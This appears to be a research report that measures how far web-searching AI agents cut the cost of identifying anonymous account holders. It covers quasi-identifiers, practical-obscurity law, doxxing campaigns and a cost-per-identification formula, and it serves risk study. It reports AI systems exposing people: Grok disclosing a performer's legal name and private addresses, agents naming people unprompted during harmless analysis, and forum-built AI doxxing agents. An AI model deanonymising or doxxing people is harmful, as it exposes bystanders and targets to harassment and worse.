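# Measuring how much AI agents lower the cost of identifying anonymous people

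## Anonymity online and why the cost of investigation has protected it

Deanonymisation means finding the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account. People write under assumed names to ask about an illness, to complain about an employer or to stay out of reach of a violent former partner, and some do it to harass others in safety. Almost all of them reveal small facts about themselves. A patient investigator could often have identified them by combining these facts, but for most accounts nobody tried, because the job took a skilled person hours and an ordinary user was not worth that much time. AI agents that search the web can now do much of this work on their own, and researchers have started to measure how much this lowers the cost.

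### Pseudonyms, profiles and names

An anonymous post has no name attached and no link to its author's other posts. A pseudonymous account keeps the same invented name, which links all its posts to each other. A single remark about a late train reveals little about its author, but eight years of remarks under one handle may include a profession, a home town, a divorce and the breed of a dog.

Much of the data treated as anonymous is pseudonymous: the publisher replaces each name with a number that still links one person's records. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) defines "anonymous" more strictly than everyday usage does. Data are "de-identified" once someone has removed or replaced the explicit identifiers, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. They are anonymous only if nobody can link or manipulate them to identify the person with confidence. Sweeney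 called it a common mistake to think that removing names makes data anonymous.

Guessing a fact about an author is also different from naming the author. A reader or a language model may infer from a set of posts that the writer is a nurse in her forties in a particular city, but that profile may fit several hundred people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) divides deanonymisation into two steps, profiling the unknown person and then matching the profile to a known identity. Researchers already knew that large language models (LLMs) could do the first step, but skill at guessing jobs and towns is weak evidence that a model can do the second. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: to name someone, a system has to gather clues, narrow the candidates and show evidence that one particular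 person is the match.

### How harmless facts single out one person

Matching works because of quasi-identifiers, facts that are harmless alone but unique or nearly unique in combination. The standard example is five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. Using the 1990 US census, Sweeney estimated that this combination was probably unique for 87% of the population (216 million of 248 million people). The figure was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

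Suppose a postcode has 25,000 residents, with ages spread evenly over 78 years and birthdays spread evenly over the year. Each further fact about a person divides the candidate pool, the set of people the investigator is searching through.

| What the investigator knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in the United States (1990) | 248,000,000 |
| + postcode | 25,000 |
| + sex | 12,500 |
| + year of birth | about 160 |
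| + month of birth | about 13 |
| + day of birth | about 0.44 |

The person sought certainly exists, so the last line is best read as the expected number of *other* people who match on everything. The chance that nobody else matches is roughly e^(−0.44), or 64%. In a postcode of 5,000 people, the same calculation gives 92%.

The 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the 1990 tables, which give ages by postcode only in coarse bands. Even at the lower figure, most Americans had a unique combination of postcode, sex and full date of birth. With only the year of birth, 0.2% were unique; adding the month raised that to 4.2%, and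 adding the day raised it to 63.3%. Many people who were not unique shared their details with only a few others. Given county, sex and full date of birth, 14.8% were unique, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer.

Multiplying fractions like this assumes that the facts are unrelated, and they often are not. Sweeney gives the example of an Illinois postcode that was mainly a retirement community, where fewer than twelve residents were under 65. Knowing that a resident was 40 would nearly identify them there, although that age is common in most places.

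Even a unique record has no name on it, so the investigator needs a second source that lists the same facts with names attached. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which came on two diskettes and gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital records that states collected and often passed on listed postcode, birth date and sex beside the diagnoses. The voter list held 54,805 people, and there were 365,000 possible combinations of those three facts (365 days, 100 years, two sexes, five postcodes), or almost seven for every voter.

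Identifying people doesn't require demographic data. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding by de Montjoye and others that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Forum posts contain many such points, but someone has to extract them from the prose.

### Practical obscurity and the law

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, attribute online privacy to the cost of investigation, because the average person was never worth the effort. The legal term for this protection is practical obscurity, which a person has when public facts about them are scattered and costly to assemble. If an identification takes ten hours at $100 an hour, someone with a grudge might pay $1,000 to unmask one critic, but hardly anyone would pay $100 million to unmask the 100,000 members of a forum. The protection was therefore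 always strong for most people but weak for those with determined enemies. Paleka and colleagues also note that it was never absolute, given data brokers, facial-search services and skilled investigators.

The term "practical obscurity" entered US case law in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A journalists' group had asked the FBI, under the Freedom of Information Act, for one man's "rap sheet", the Bureau's summary of his criminal history. The group argued that he had almost no privacy interest in the summary because the events in it had already been public. The US Supreme Court disagreed and adopted the government's phrase. It saw "a vast difference" between records that might be found through a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. It also reasoned that federal spending on compiling and indexing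 these files showed that their contents were not otherwise freely available. The ruling concerns what an agency must release under that Act, and in a footnote the Court set aside the question of whether the Constitution protects the same interest.

The European counterpart is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). A man wanted Google to stop showing a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts to people who searched for his name. The Court reasoned that searching for a name gives any internet user a structured overview of a person's life, built from facts that otherwise could not have been connected, or "only with great difficulty". Google could therefore be required to remove the link even though the notice was true, lawful and still on the newspaper's own site. The Court weighed this right to removal against the public's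 interest in the information, which grows with the person's role in public life. The right also applies only to searches for a name, whereas someone trying to unmask an account starts with facts and without a name.

In US constitutional law, the related idea is the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many facts about a person over time can amount to a government "search" under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone could have observed each fact singly. The theory is usually applied to location records. The newest ruling in the area, the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), goes further for phone location data by not requiring collection over a long period. Police investigating a robbery had obtained location histories from Google for phones near the scene, covering at most two hours. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a search, rejecting the government's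 argument that the period was too short, as Macdonald reported in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (2026). The Court also objected that a database of such records lets police reconstruct people's past movements with no real effort.

These rulings bind government agencies, search engines and the police, but they don't stop a private person from compiling information that is already on the open web. The main obstacle was the labour it took.

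### Two early identifications

Two data releases in 2006 became the standard proof that removing names does not make people anonymous. They are also good evidence of what it used to take to identify someone.

In October of that year the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, and offered $1 million to whoever could best improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm compared a handful of known ratings with every record, gave more weight to obscure films, tolerated mistakes, and returned no match unless the best candidate scored well above the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even with two of the eight wrong and the dates off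 by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, they narrowed the candidates from 480,189 to the equivalent of about eight.

Those percentages come from simulations, in which the researchers drew the "known" ratings from the dataset itself. To link records to real people, they used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users, and the algorithm matched two of them. Both matches were statistically very strong, but the researchers had no independently known answers to check them against, and they called the result a proof of concept. Going further would have required far more outside data, and the algorithm was built for film ratings, so it would not have worked on posts from a tax law forum.

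Narayanan and Shmatikov also argued that when records have thousands of possible entries, a publisher can't list the quasi-identifiers in advance and blur them, as earlier work had assumed. Any fact an attacker knows about someone can help find that person's record. For the same reason, a user can't list in advance which facts are safe to mention in a post.

The other release came from the internet company AOL, which published the search queries of hundreds of thousands of users with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* worked out who one user was by reading her queries, and she confirmed it. Ko and colleagues group this case with Netflix as one that took expertise and laborious checking, but contemporary accounts suggest it was easier than that. The newspaper wrote that the trail "did not take much investigating", and the blog post *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher*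 (2006) reports that one of the reporters said they had found her easily. Skill was therefore not always the obstacle, but a person still had to read each user's queries. Even at one hour each, half a million search histories would take about 250 years of full-time work.

### What a search-enabled agent changes

A search-enabled agent is a language model that plans, searches the web and uses tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Given an account's posts, it can build a profile, look for people who fit, weigh the evidence for each candidate, and return a name or nothing. Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier automated attacks needed structured data, such as tables of ratings, and that anything else needed a skilled investigator, whose time went to valuable targets. An agent can work from ordinary prose and doesn't need to be rebuilt when the subject changes, for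 example from films to complaints about a job. Ko and colleagues have since used agents to repeat both the Netflix and AOL cases without a purpose-built algorithm.

The models use the same clues a good investigator would, but at lower cost. Lermen and colleagues do not claim that the models find clues an investigator would miss. A test of only whether an agent *can* identify someone would therefore reveal little that is new. Besides lowering the cost, Ko and colleagues found, agents sometimes name the person behind a record when the user has asked only for a harmless analysis of it, which the Netflix algorithm could not have done by accident.

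A cheap attempt at identification is of little use if it produces the wrong name, and a wrong name can lead to harassment of a bystander. Studies therefore need to measure at least three quantities. Suppose an agent examines 100 pseudonymous accounts whose owners could all be identified, and it returns 50 names, 45 of them correct.

- Precision is the share of the returned names that are right: 45 of 50, or 90%.
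- Recall is the share of the identifiable people whom the agent correctly names: 45 of 100, or 45%.
- An abstention is a case in which the agent returns no name. Here there are 50.

Precision usually falls as recall rises. An agent that answers only when it is nearly certain might name 20 people out of 100, all correctly, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. If the same agent had to answer every time, it might get 55 right, and both figures would be 55%. Neither figure means much without the other and the size of the candidate pool. Random guessing is right half the time when there are two candidates, as Lermen and colleagues observe, but almost never when there are 10,000.

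Paleka and colleagues report that agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Their agents, however, started with the names of consenting volunteers and looked for private facts about them, whereas identifying an anonymous person means starting with an account and looking for a name. It is still mostly unknown how much the cost of that second task has fallen, for whom, and how to measure the change.

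## How people are identified by hand: investigators and doxxing campaigns

Measuring how much agents lower the cost of identifying someone requires knowing the cost without them. Professional investigators and doxxers have long done this work by hand. The investigators practise open-source intelligence (OSINT), which uses only sources anyone can consult or buy, and many teach and discuss their methods. Doxxers publish someone's identity or private details without consent, usually to expose them to harassment. They seldom explain how they work, but researchers have counted the files they post and interviewed their victims.

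### The stages of an investigation

*Compete, Collaborate, Investigate* (Belghith, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2022) describes OSINT work as a cycle of discovery, verification, preservation and publication. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) lists seven steps, from collection to dissemination. The narrower job of finding out who runs an account can be divided into five stages: collecting traces, inferring a profile, generating candidates, corroborating, and deciding whether to name anyone.

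Collecting traces means gathering the account's posts and any other accounts that may have the same owner. Identity resolution, or deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person, takes judgement because strangers often share a nickname. The rest of the work mostly takes patience. In *The AI Spy*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the corporate investigator Sarah Cammarata says that collecting data can take days or weeks. In the same article, Kurt Luther, who co-wrote the Belghith study, calls OSINT tedious and says the best investigators learn some programming to get through it. But one investigator told Belghith and colleagues that websites' interfaces change so often that automated tools return faulty data, and that working by hand was more useful. Attributing a stranger's account to the target is a worse error, because every later stage then builds on facts about two people.

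To infer a profile, the investigator reads the posts and notes what they suggest about the author's job, age, town and habits. This takes general knowledge, such as recognising a regional word or the shift pattern of a particular trade. Reading 3,000 posts at ten seconds each takes more than eight hours. Some of the inferences will be wrong, because people joke, exaggerate, repeat other people's stories and move house. If an investigator draws five conclusions, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An investigator who rules out everyone who doesn't fit all five will therefore discard the right person 41% of the time. For this reason, a good investigator tolerates a few mismatches, as Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix algorithm did.

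Next the investigator needs to find named people who fit the profile. This requires knowing which records exist and who holds them, and the time it takes depends on how many candidates the records produce. If 200 people fit and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours. Another reliable fact that rules out half of them saves 25 hours. If the right person isn't in the records, all of that time is wasted and the best match is the wrong person.

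Corroboration means looking for evidence that fits one candidate and nobody else. An investigator who already has a favourite tends to notice whatever supports that choice. Evidence can also look independent when it is not. If there are 100 candidates and each wrong one has a one-in-twenty chance of matching a clue by accident, about five wrong candidates should match on average. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength cuts that number to about 0.25, but a clue from a website that copied the first leaves it at about five.

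Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in OSINT and related investigations and found that most of the work on the investigative process dealt with collection and analysis, with little on verification or reporting. Cammarata says that anything a language model returns needs checking two or three times against other sources. An agent may therefore save days of collection but add some hours of checking.

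Deciding whether to name someone takes little time, but it determines who gets hurt. The OSINT community's rules favour transparency, forbid deception and limit investigators to observing without making contact. Belghith and colleagues recount that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, some novices publicly named people who had not been involved. One experienced investigator, working from much the same public material, sent findings to the FBI instead and asked followers not to post unconfirmed names. That work led to two arrests.

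### Novices, experts and contests

The 14 experts in that study were interviewed between October 2020 and January 2021, before LLM chatbots came into wide use, so they were describing manual work. At least eight of them thought that newcomers focused on tools at the expense of reasoning. One complained that beginners ask for a list of every tool and "don't learn the tradecraft behind it". All 14 said that experts tend to be generalists, because no one can master every kind of source, and that they learn a lot from each other. Newcomers usually start on low-risk tasks, often by following a solved case step by step with a mentor.

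Belghith and colleagues write that experts succeed more often than novices and have fewer mishaps, but they support this with a handful of well-known cases, not a measured comparison. They also define an expert partly as someone who follows the community's ethical rules, so a doxxer would not count as one, however skilled. Some of the experts' better record may therefore come from restraint, which a skilled professional hired to unmask a critic could lack.

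Contests come closer to a measurement. In a "capture the flag" competition, teams investigate a problem and score points for correct findings. The organisations in the study used fabricated data, the online lives of real volunteers, photographs whose location players had to work out, and real missing-person cases. Fabricated cases have a known answer but lack the clutter of a real life, while nobody may know the answer to a missing-person case. Volunteers provide both realism and a known answer. The organisers of the volunteer contest remembered a team of three who did very well after working for three or four hours, hardly speaking, which adds up to nine to twelve hours of labour.

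To calculate cost per correct identification (all spending on attempts and checking, divided by the number of people correctly named), the organisers would have to record hours, failures and wrong names as well as points. The teams are also not fully independent, because competitors at the same contest explained to each other how they had found the answers. Some organisers encourage this. In *CoSINT*, Venkatagiri, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed a contest around collaboration, with misinformation as its subject.

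Novices can be useful when someone experienced directs them. Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, designed a system in which professionals who cannot keep up with the volume of material train crowds of novices to help. Luther says in the Communications of the ACM article that crowds add breadth and local knowledge, while experts add experience and ethical guidance. Doxxing campaigns usually involve a crowd without that ethical guidance.

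### What dox files contain

"Doxxing" covers several acts, and only some of them involve working out who someone is. The philosopher David Douglas distinguished three types. Deanonymising doxxing links a pseudonym to a real person, targeting doxxing reveals where someone lives or how to reach them, and delegitimising doxxing reveals something intimate or discrediting. *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) found these categories too coarse for the tweets in its sample, but they are useful here because the types require such different amounts of effort. Finding a named person's address, for example, takes much less work than identifying the person behind an anonymous account.

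The first large count of doxxing dates from 2017. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues collected 1,737,887 posts from a text-sharing site and two anonymous forums over about thirteen weeks. A text classifier flagged 5,530 of them (0.3%) as dox files, of which 4,528 were unique. These totals are approximate, because only 81% of the files the classifier flagged in a trial were doxes. The researchers then coded 464 of the files by hand.

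About 90% of the hand-coded files gave an address, 61% a phone number, 54% an email address, 51% details of family members and a third a date of birth. Of the targets, 82% were male. Their average age was about 22, and the youngest was 10. The coders recognised only five celebrities, and they classified another 53 targets as gamers and 17 as hackers from the accounts listed. Doxxers gave a motive in 132 files. In 68 they claimed to be punishing a wrong against someone else, in 52 they were taking revenge for a wrong against themselves, and in only five was the motive political.

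Doxxers like to take credit, so the researchers could look for teams. They found 251 aliases in the files and linked any two that shared a credit or followed each other on Twitter. Sixty-one aliases belonged to groups of four or more in which every alias was linked to every other, and the largest group had 11 members. The real networks were probably larger, because doxxers change aliases and some of their accounts were private.

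Some of the files came from commercial services, which compiled a dox for as little as $5. These services probably look up known people in existing databases, since $5 would hardly cover the hours a skilled person might spend reading eight years of posts to identify someone. The baseline cost therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows at the start and which records are for sale. Where a leaked record already links a username to a name, deanonymisation was cheap before AI, so an agent can reduce the cost by less.

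Nobody knows how often these doxes named the right person. Snyder and colleagues checked 36 files that gave both a postal address and an IP address, and in 32 of them the two addresses were in the same region. This suggests that the details in each file belonged to the same person, but that could still have been the wrong person. The researchers chose not to check further because doing so would have continued the doxxers' work. The disclosures in the Twitter study could not be verified either. The study describes attackers who may be bluffing when they reply to a non-technical user with a random IP address and map coordinates to frighten them.

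Among Instagram accounts that appeared in a dox file in summer 2016, 17% became more private or closed, against 0.1% of randomly chosen accounts. The figure for doxxed accounts fell to 6% after Instagram introduced filters for abusive comments, although both groups of doxxed accounts were small (87 and 141). Across all the networks studied, more than a third of the moves towards privacy came within 24 hours of the file's appearance, so a correction two days later would come after many people had already reacted.

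### Four campaigns

After the Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013, crowds of online volunteers, most of them untrained, searched for the bombers, relying mainly on public pictures such as spectators' photographs. They named an innocent man, and strangers harassed his family. This happened within about four days, as the police had identified the actual bombers by 19 April. Belghith and colleagues treat the case as the best-known example of misidentification by amateurs.

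The volunteers had plenty of people to collect material but no way to corroborate what they found. If one spectator in a hundred looks suspicious in a photograph, a crowd of 10,000 yields a hundred suspects, and a photograph alone cannot rule them out. Thousands of people repeating a name may all have got it from the same post, even though the repetition can feel like confirmation.

Harassment forums have more practice and often better data. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* describes Soyjak.party, an anonymous forum whose users run campaigns they call "raids", mostly against private individuals. (Open Measures sells monitoring of such sites to security teams, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.) Users there identified new targets by combining fragments of old breached records, many of them incomplete or out of date, which took patience more than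 advanced technique. An older example is DoxBin, a doxxing forum that a member of a neo-Nazi network helped run. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *The Continuing Threat of Doxing as an Extremist Tactic*, DoxBin facilitated "swatting", in which a caller invents a violent emergency so that armed police go to the victim's home. If the dox lists an outdated address, the police can end up confronting whoever lives there now.

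The Russian campaign against the families of Ukrainian soldiers was on a larger scale. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe, reports that the campaign reached hundreds of families and that similar doxxing has since spread into Central Europe. With a Polish newsroom and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, VSquare examined the tools, bots and online channels that Russians used to collect and publish personal data, including details as ordinary as a phone number or a workplace. The purpose was to intimidate, which an attacker can do without uncovering a secret identity, for example by showing a soldier's mother that strangers know where she lives.

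In China, people call doxxing "opening the box". For *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in mainland China who had been doxxed, selected from 120 respondents to a screening survey. Most of the incidents began with an argument, such as one over a basketball match or a celebrity's costume. The survivors described two kinds of attacker. The rarer kind had technical skill or access to leaked and black-market data, and produced the most sensitive details. One survivor's former partner reportedly had contacts who could buy a person's whole profile, including relatives' details, for a few thousand yuan (several hundred dollars).

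More often, the attackers were ordinary users: fans, classmates, colleagues, former partners or strangers from a comment section. They relied on traces that anyone could search for and on screenshots from acquaintances. One survivor traced his attacker, who turned out to be a secondary-school pupil. Another described a gaming streamer who encouraged teenage followers to dox people because, he thought, they were easy to incite. China's real-name rules tie phone numbers and accounts to verified identities, which makes leaked fragments easier to link.

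Survivors of doxxing reported insomnia, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts, lost work, and deliveries of knives and funeral goods. Attackers phoned one man's parents, who ran a business and could not ignore calls that might be from customers. Seven of the 18 started to dox their attackers in return, though none went through with it.

These accounts come from victims, most of them students, who usually had to guess who had attacked them and how. The sample includes only people the attackers found, not failed attempts or strangers attacked by mistake because their details resembled someone else's, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. It is better evidence about who takes part. A grudge, some free time and help from other people seem to have been enough for most of these attacks.

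### Cases in which AI helped

Evidence of AI in real attacks is still patchy. In November 2026, Matias (2026), a researcher of online communities, asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

In the best-known individual case, from February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok disclosed the legal name and address of an adult performer who had used a stage name for more than a decade, according to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. The performer said that her legal name became public only after this, and that other automated systems then spread it across the internet. Whoever asked Grok needed no investigative skill, but it is unclear whether Grok worked the name out from scattered clues or repeated an existing record. If it repeated a record, a person might have found the name in a few minutes, and the uplift (the difference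 that the AI system makes to what an attacker achieves) would be small even though the harm was large.

In December 2025, the magazine Futurism tested Grok more systematically by entering the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Sherman (2026) recounts in *Dear Chatbots* that Grok returned a correct, current home address for at least ten of them. This is targeting in Douglas's terms, because the testers started with names. A chatbot that does this well saves a harasser the work of finding an address after identifying someone, but the test does not measure whether Grok can identify an anonymous person.

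The main evidence about states comes from AI companies' own reports. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described surveillance operations it had found and disrupted between January and July. State-linked organisations, contractors and commercial spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents living abroad. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, published an analysis in October. All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic's report, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), so their analysis does not independently confirm them.

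A company can also report only what it notices. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had found a Chinese tool, which it named Peer Review, for gathering anti-Chinese posts from social media in real time. The tool ran on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision. Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that OpenAI found it because the developers had used OpenAI's products to debug their code. More careful developers might have escaped notice. Collecting posts is only the start of an investigation, and this case is not evidence that the tool could identify the people who wrote them.

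The clearest evidence of harassers building their own systems comes from the forum Soyjak.party. In July 2026, Open Measures published a study of AI doxxing tools that the forum's users had developed since October 2025. Antipov (2026) reported the details in August in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Doxxing at the push of a button, without experience"). Open Measures found discussions of at least three tools. The developers had connected existing language models to databases of leaked records and to search services, rather than training their own model. Forum members tried the first tool on real targets and suggested improvements, which its developer gradually added.

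In March 2026 another user announced what they called a fully autonomous doxxing agent, which they said could produce a complete dossier from one request with almost no help. Nobody has published a test of its accuracy, but Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals. Forum users warned each other that the models mixed up different people and invented details.

It is uncertain how far the tools have spread. The researchers found mentions of them on Kiwi Farms, another forum known for harassment, and in a Discord channel. Antipov concludes that the technology has left its original site, but Open Measures wrote in its own September summary that AI doxxing remains largely limited to Soyjak.party. Open Measures' more cautious wording seems right, because a mention is weaker evidence than a report on a victim.

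These tools start with a name or another identifier and search leaked data for it. They therefore save time mostly in collecting information, and little in the harder task of identifying an unknown author from their prose. An experiment limited to the open web would leave out the leaked data these attackers use, but supplying real leaked records would expose the people in them. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the people and their leaked records.

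### Four attacker profiles for tests

These attackers differ in skill, how many people they want to identify, which data they can reach and how sure they need to be before they act, so no single profile can represent them all. The four profiles below cover most of the documented cases. The amounts of time they list are reasonable settings for a test, not measurements.

| Profile | People and time | Data | When they name someone |
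|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | One person, one evening | Open web | When a candidate seems to fit |
| Crowd | Dozens or more, a few days | Open web, leaked records, acquaintances | When enough members agree |
| Hired professional | One to three people, days or weeks | Open web, commercial databases | When the evidence would satisfy the client |
| State or company at scale | A staffed system, thousands of targets | All of these, plus its own records | When a score passes a set threshold |

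The lone novice corresponds to the angry classmate or former partner described in the Chinese interviews. This attacker often knows the target already, so a test that provides only the account's posts will understate what they can do. One version of the test should also give the novice a few private facts, such as the target's school or a mutual friend. Novices are likely to stop at the first plausible name, so the test has to let them submit a wrong one.

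To measure how well a crowd identifies people, researchers need participants who can see each other's suggestions. Combining the answers of fifty people who worked alone would leave out the copying that made the online search for the Boston Marathon bombers so harmful. The total effort includes every member's time, even if each of them spends only ten minutes on the search for fun.

The hired professional should be an investigator with tested skill and a fixed budget, because real investigators' budgets determine when they give up. Cheap dox-for-hire services don't fit this profile because they mostly sell lookups. Professionals often return no name when the evidence is poor, so the instructions should state how much a wrong name would harm the client. Otherwise, the test will measure the investigator's personal caution.

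A state or company differs from other investigators mainly in how many people it tries to identify. A test of how much AI agents would help it should therefore use a large set of accounts under one total budget, and let the system choose which to pursue or drop. A state or company can tolerate many failures if the other attempts cost little. It may also tolerate many wrong names, since most of the harm falls on the people wrongly named.

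## Defining uplift as a change in the cost of a correct identification

The same AI agent may help one attacker a great deal and another hardly at all. A stalker looking for one particular person cares mainly about the chance of success, while a company monitoring a forum cares about the cost per person identified. Researchers who pick a measure after seeing their results could make the same agent look either dangerous or harmless, so they need to decide beforehand what counts as uplift, what to compare the agent with and how to calculate the cost of an identification.

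### Four kinds of uplift

An agent can help an attacker in four ways, and each needs its own measure:

- The attacker identifies more people. The measure is the share of targets correctly named with the agent, minus the share without it.
- Each identification takes less money or time. The measure is the cost per correct identification, in dollars or in hours of human work.
- The attacker needs less skill. The measure is how much the agent narrows the gap between novices and experts.
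- The attacker handles more targets at once. The measure is how many accounts an attacker with a fixed staff can get through in, say, a week.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it identifies 30 people out of 100 where an investigator would have identified 40, but at about a twentieth of the cost, it is a good choice for someone who would settle for any of the 100 and a poor one for someone looking for a particular person. A single combined score would hide this trade-off. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which compared language models, agents and people at compiling profiles of 30 consenting computer scientists, scored efficiency, coverage and effectiveness separately.

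### The same attacker without the agent

Real attackers already have search engines, leaked records and people-search services, which sell addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names. A useful measure of uplift therefore compares an attacker who has the agent with the same attacker working on the same accounts with all of these tools but without the agent. An attacker with no tools is a poor baseline because they identify nobody. Their cost per identification is infinite, so any tool that ever succeeds would have infinite uplift.

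An experiment on email shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, as a criminal might search stolen email. A language model found more than 600, with a precision above 95%, for roughly $60 to $100. Existing commercial software found about 300, with a precision just under 70%, for $1.50. Compared with that software, the model's uplift was about 300 more passwords and fewer false alarms, at 40 or more times the price.

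For some crimes, the natural baseline is human labour. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compares AI agents with scam-centre workers at running romance scams and finds that agents cut the cost by more than 90%. The savings came from mid-sized open models, because the safety features of the most advanced models withstood misuse and very small models could not run the scam on their own. A test of identification should also use whichever agent is cheapest for the attacker after accounting for refusals and failures, which may not be the most capable one.

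The baseline also changes over time, because people who work "by hand" now use AI too. The investigators in the comparison by Paleka and colleagues could use their normal professional tools and AI, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* ("AI can already dox everyone", 2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The eighteenfold saving is therefore relative to professionals who may already have had some help from AI. It would probably be larger relative to a professional from 2020. Someone deciding whether to release a new agent needs today's baseline, while someone asking how much AI as a whole has eroded practical obscurity needs the older one. Researchers should state the date of their baseline and list the tools it allows.

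### Deriving the cost

Suppose an attacker tries to identify the owners of N accounts. Each attempt costs *a* in labour, computing and search fees, whether or not it returns a name. A share *r* of the attempts return the right name, a share *f* return a wrong one, and the rest return no name. The attacker then checks each returned name at a cost of *v*.

The attempts cost N × a in total, and the checks cost N × v(r + f). The attacker ends up with N × r correct names. Dividing the total cost by the number of correct names removes N and gives the cost per correct identification, K:

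K = (a + v(r + f)) / r

The figures below are invented, although the agent's $3 is within the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile.

| | Investigator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (a) | $200 | $3 |
| Cost of checking a name (v) | $20 | $20 |
| Correctly named (r) | 40% | 30% |
| Wrongly named (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Attempts on 100 accounts | $20,000 | $300 |
| Checks on 100 accounts | $1,000 | $800 |
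| Cost per correct identification (K) | $525 | about $37 |

The agent makes a correct identification about 14 times cheaper. Without the cost of checking, the ratio would be 50 ($500 against $10). Since precision is r / (r + f), K can also be written as a/r + v/precision, where the second term is the cost of checking. The ratio falls because checking adds a similar amount to both costs, $25 to the investigator's $500 and $27 to the agent's $10.

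The cost of checking therefore limits how far K can fall. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords. If the agent's cost fell by a factor of 100, from $3 to $0.03, K would fall only from $37 to $27. To lower K much further, the attacker would need cheaper checks or more precise answers.

Checking also limits speed. At $100 an hour, a $20 check takes 12 minutes. An investigator would need about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to try 1,000 accounts and check the results. Copies of the agent could try all 1,000 in parallel, but a person would still have to spend 80 hours checking the 400 names.

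The cost of real checking depends on the evidence. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, it named 11 people. The researchers compared each match with the transcript by hand, rejected two, and still could not be sure of the true success rate. Carlini and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a model to look for security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. The run cost $270 and flagged 54 extensions, of which only 19 had real flaws, so the model alone cost $14 per real flaw. Having a $50-an-hour expert spend an hour on each report would have raised that to $156.

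Carlini and colleagues expect the cost of false alarms to fall to almost nothing once models can verify their own findings. A model can test a software attack by running it, but there is no equivalent test for an identification, and a second agent checking the first one's answer may rely on the same misleading web page.

Some attackers, such as a harasser who posts the first plausible name, don't check names at all. For them, v is zero and the ratio of 50 is correct. But ten of the 40 names that the agent returns belong to bystanders. K excludes the harm to them because the attacker doesn't bear it, so researchers should always report precision beside K.

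K also doesn't always reflect refusals. In *Profiling for Pennies*, one model working without web search refused none of the requests and another refused 97%. If an agent refuses half of all requests immediately and at no charge, the attacker spends half as much and identifies half as many people, so K stays the same. The refusals still protect half of the people the agent could have exposed, but only a count of the people identified would show this.

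The share r covers every account the attacker tries, whereas recall counts only people who could be identified. A test set in which everyone can be identified therefore understates the cost of a correct identification, and the error is large if most real accounts reveal too little. If only one account in ten could be identified and wrong names were no more common than before, K would rise to about $187 for the agent and $5,070 for the investigator.

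Another problem is that the agent's 30 people may be the 30 easiest to identify. Comparing costs at the same level of success avoids this. 爱范儿 reports that the agent in the Paleka study spent $16 to reach the score that cost the investigators $284.

Finally, uplift depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. For example, a novice might spend six hours on each account, value that time at $15 an hour, and identify 5% of accounts correctly and 20% incorrectly. If each check costs $20, K is $1,900. If the agent lowers this to the same $37, identification becomes about 52 times cheaper for the novice, compared with 14 times for the investigator. Only a trial can show whether novices do as well with an agent as experts do.

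### Set-up costs

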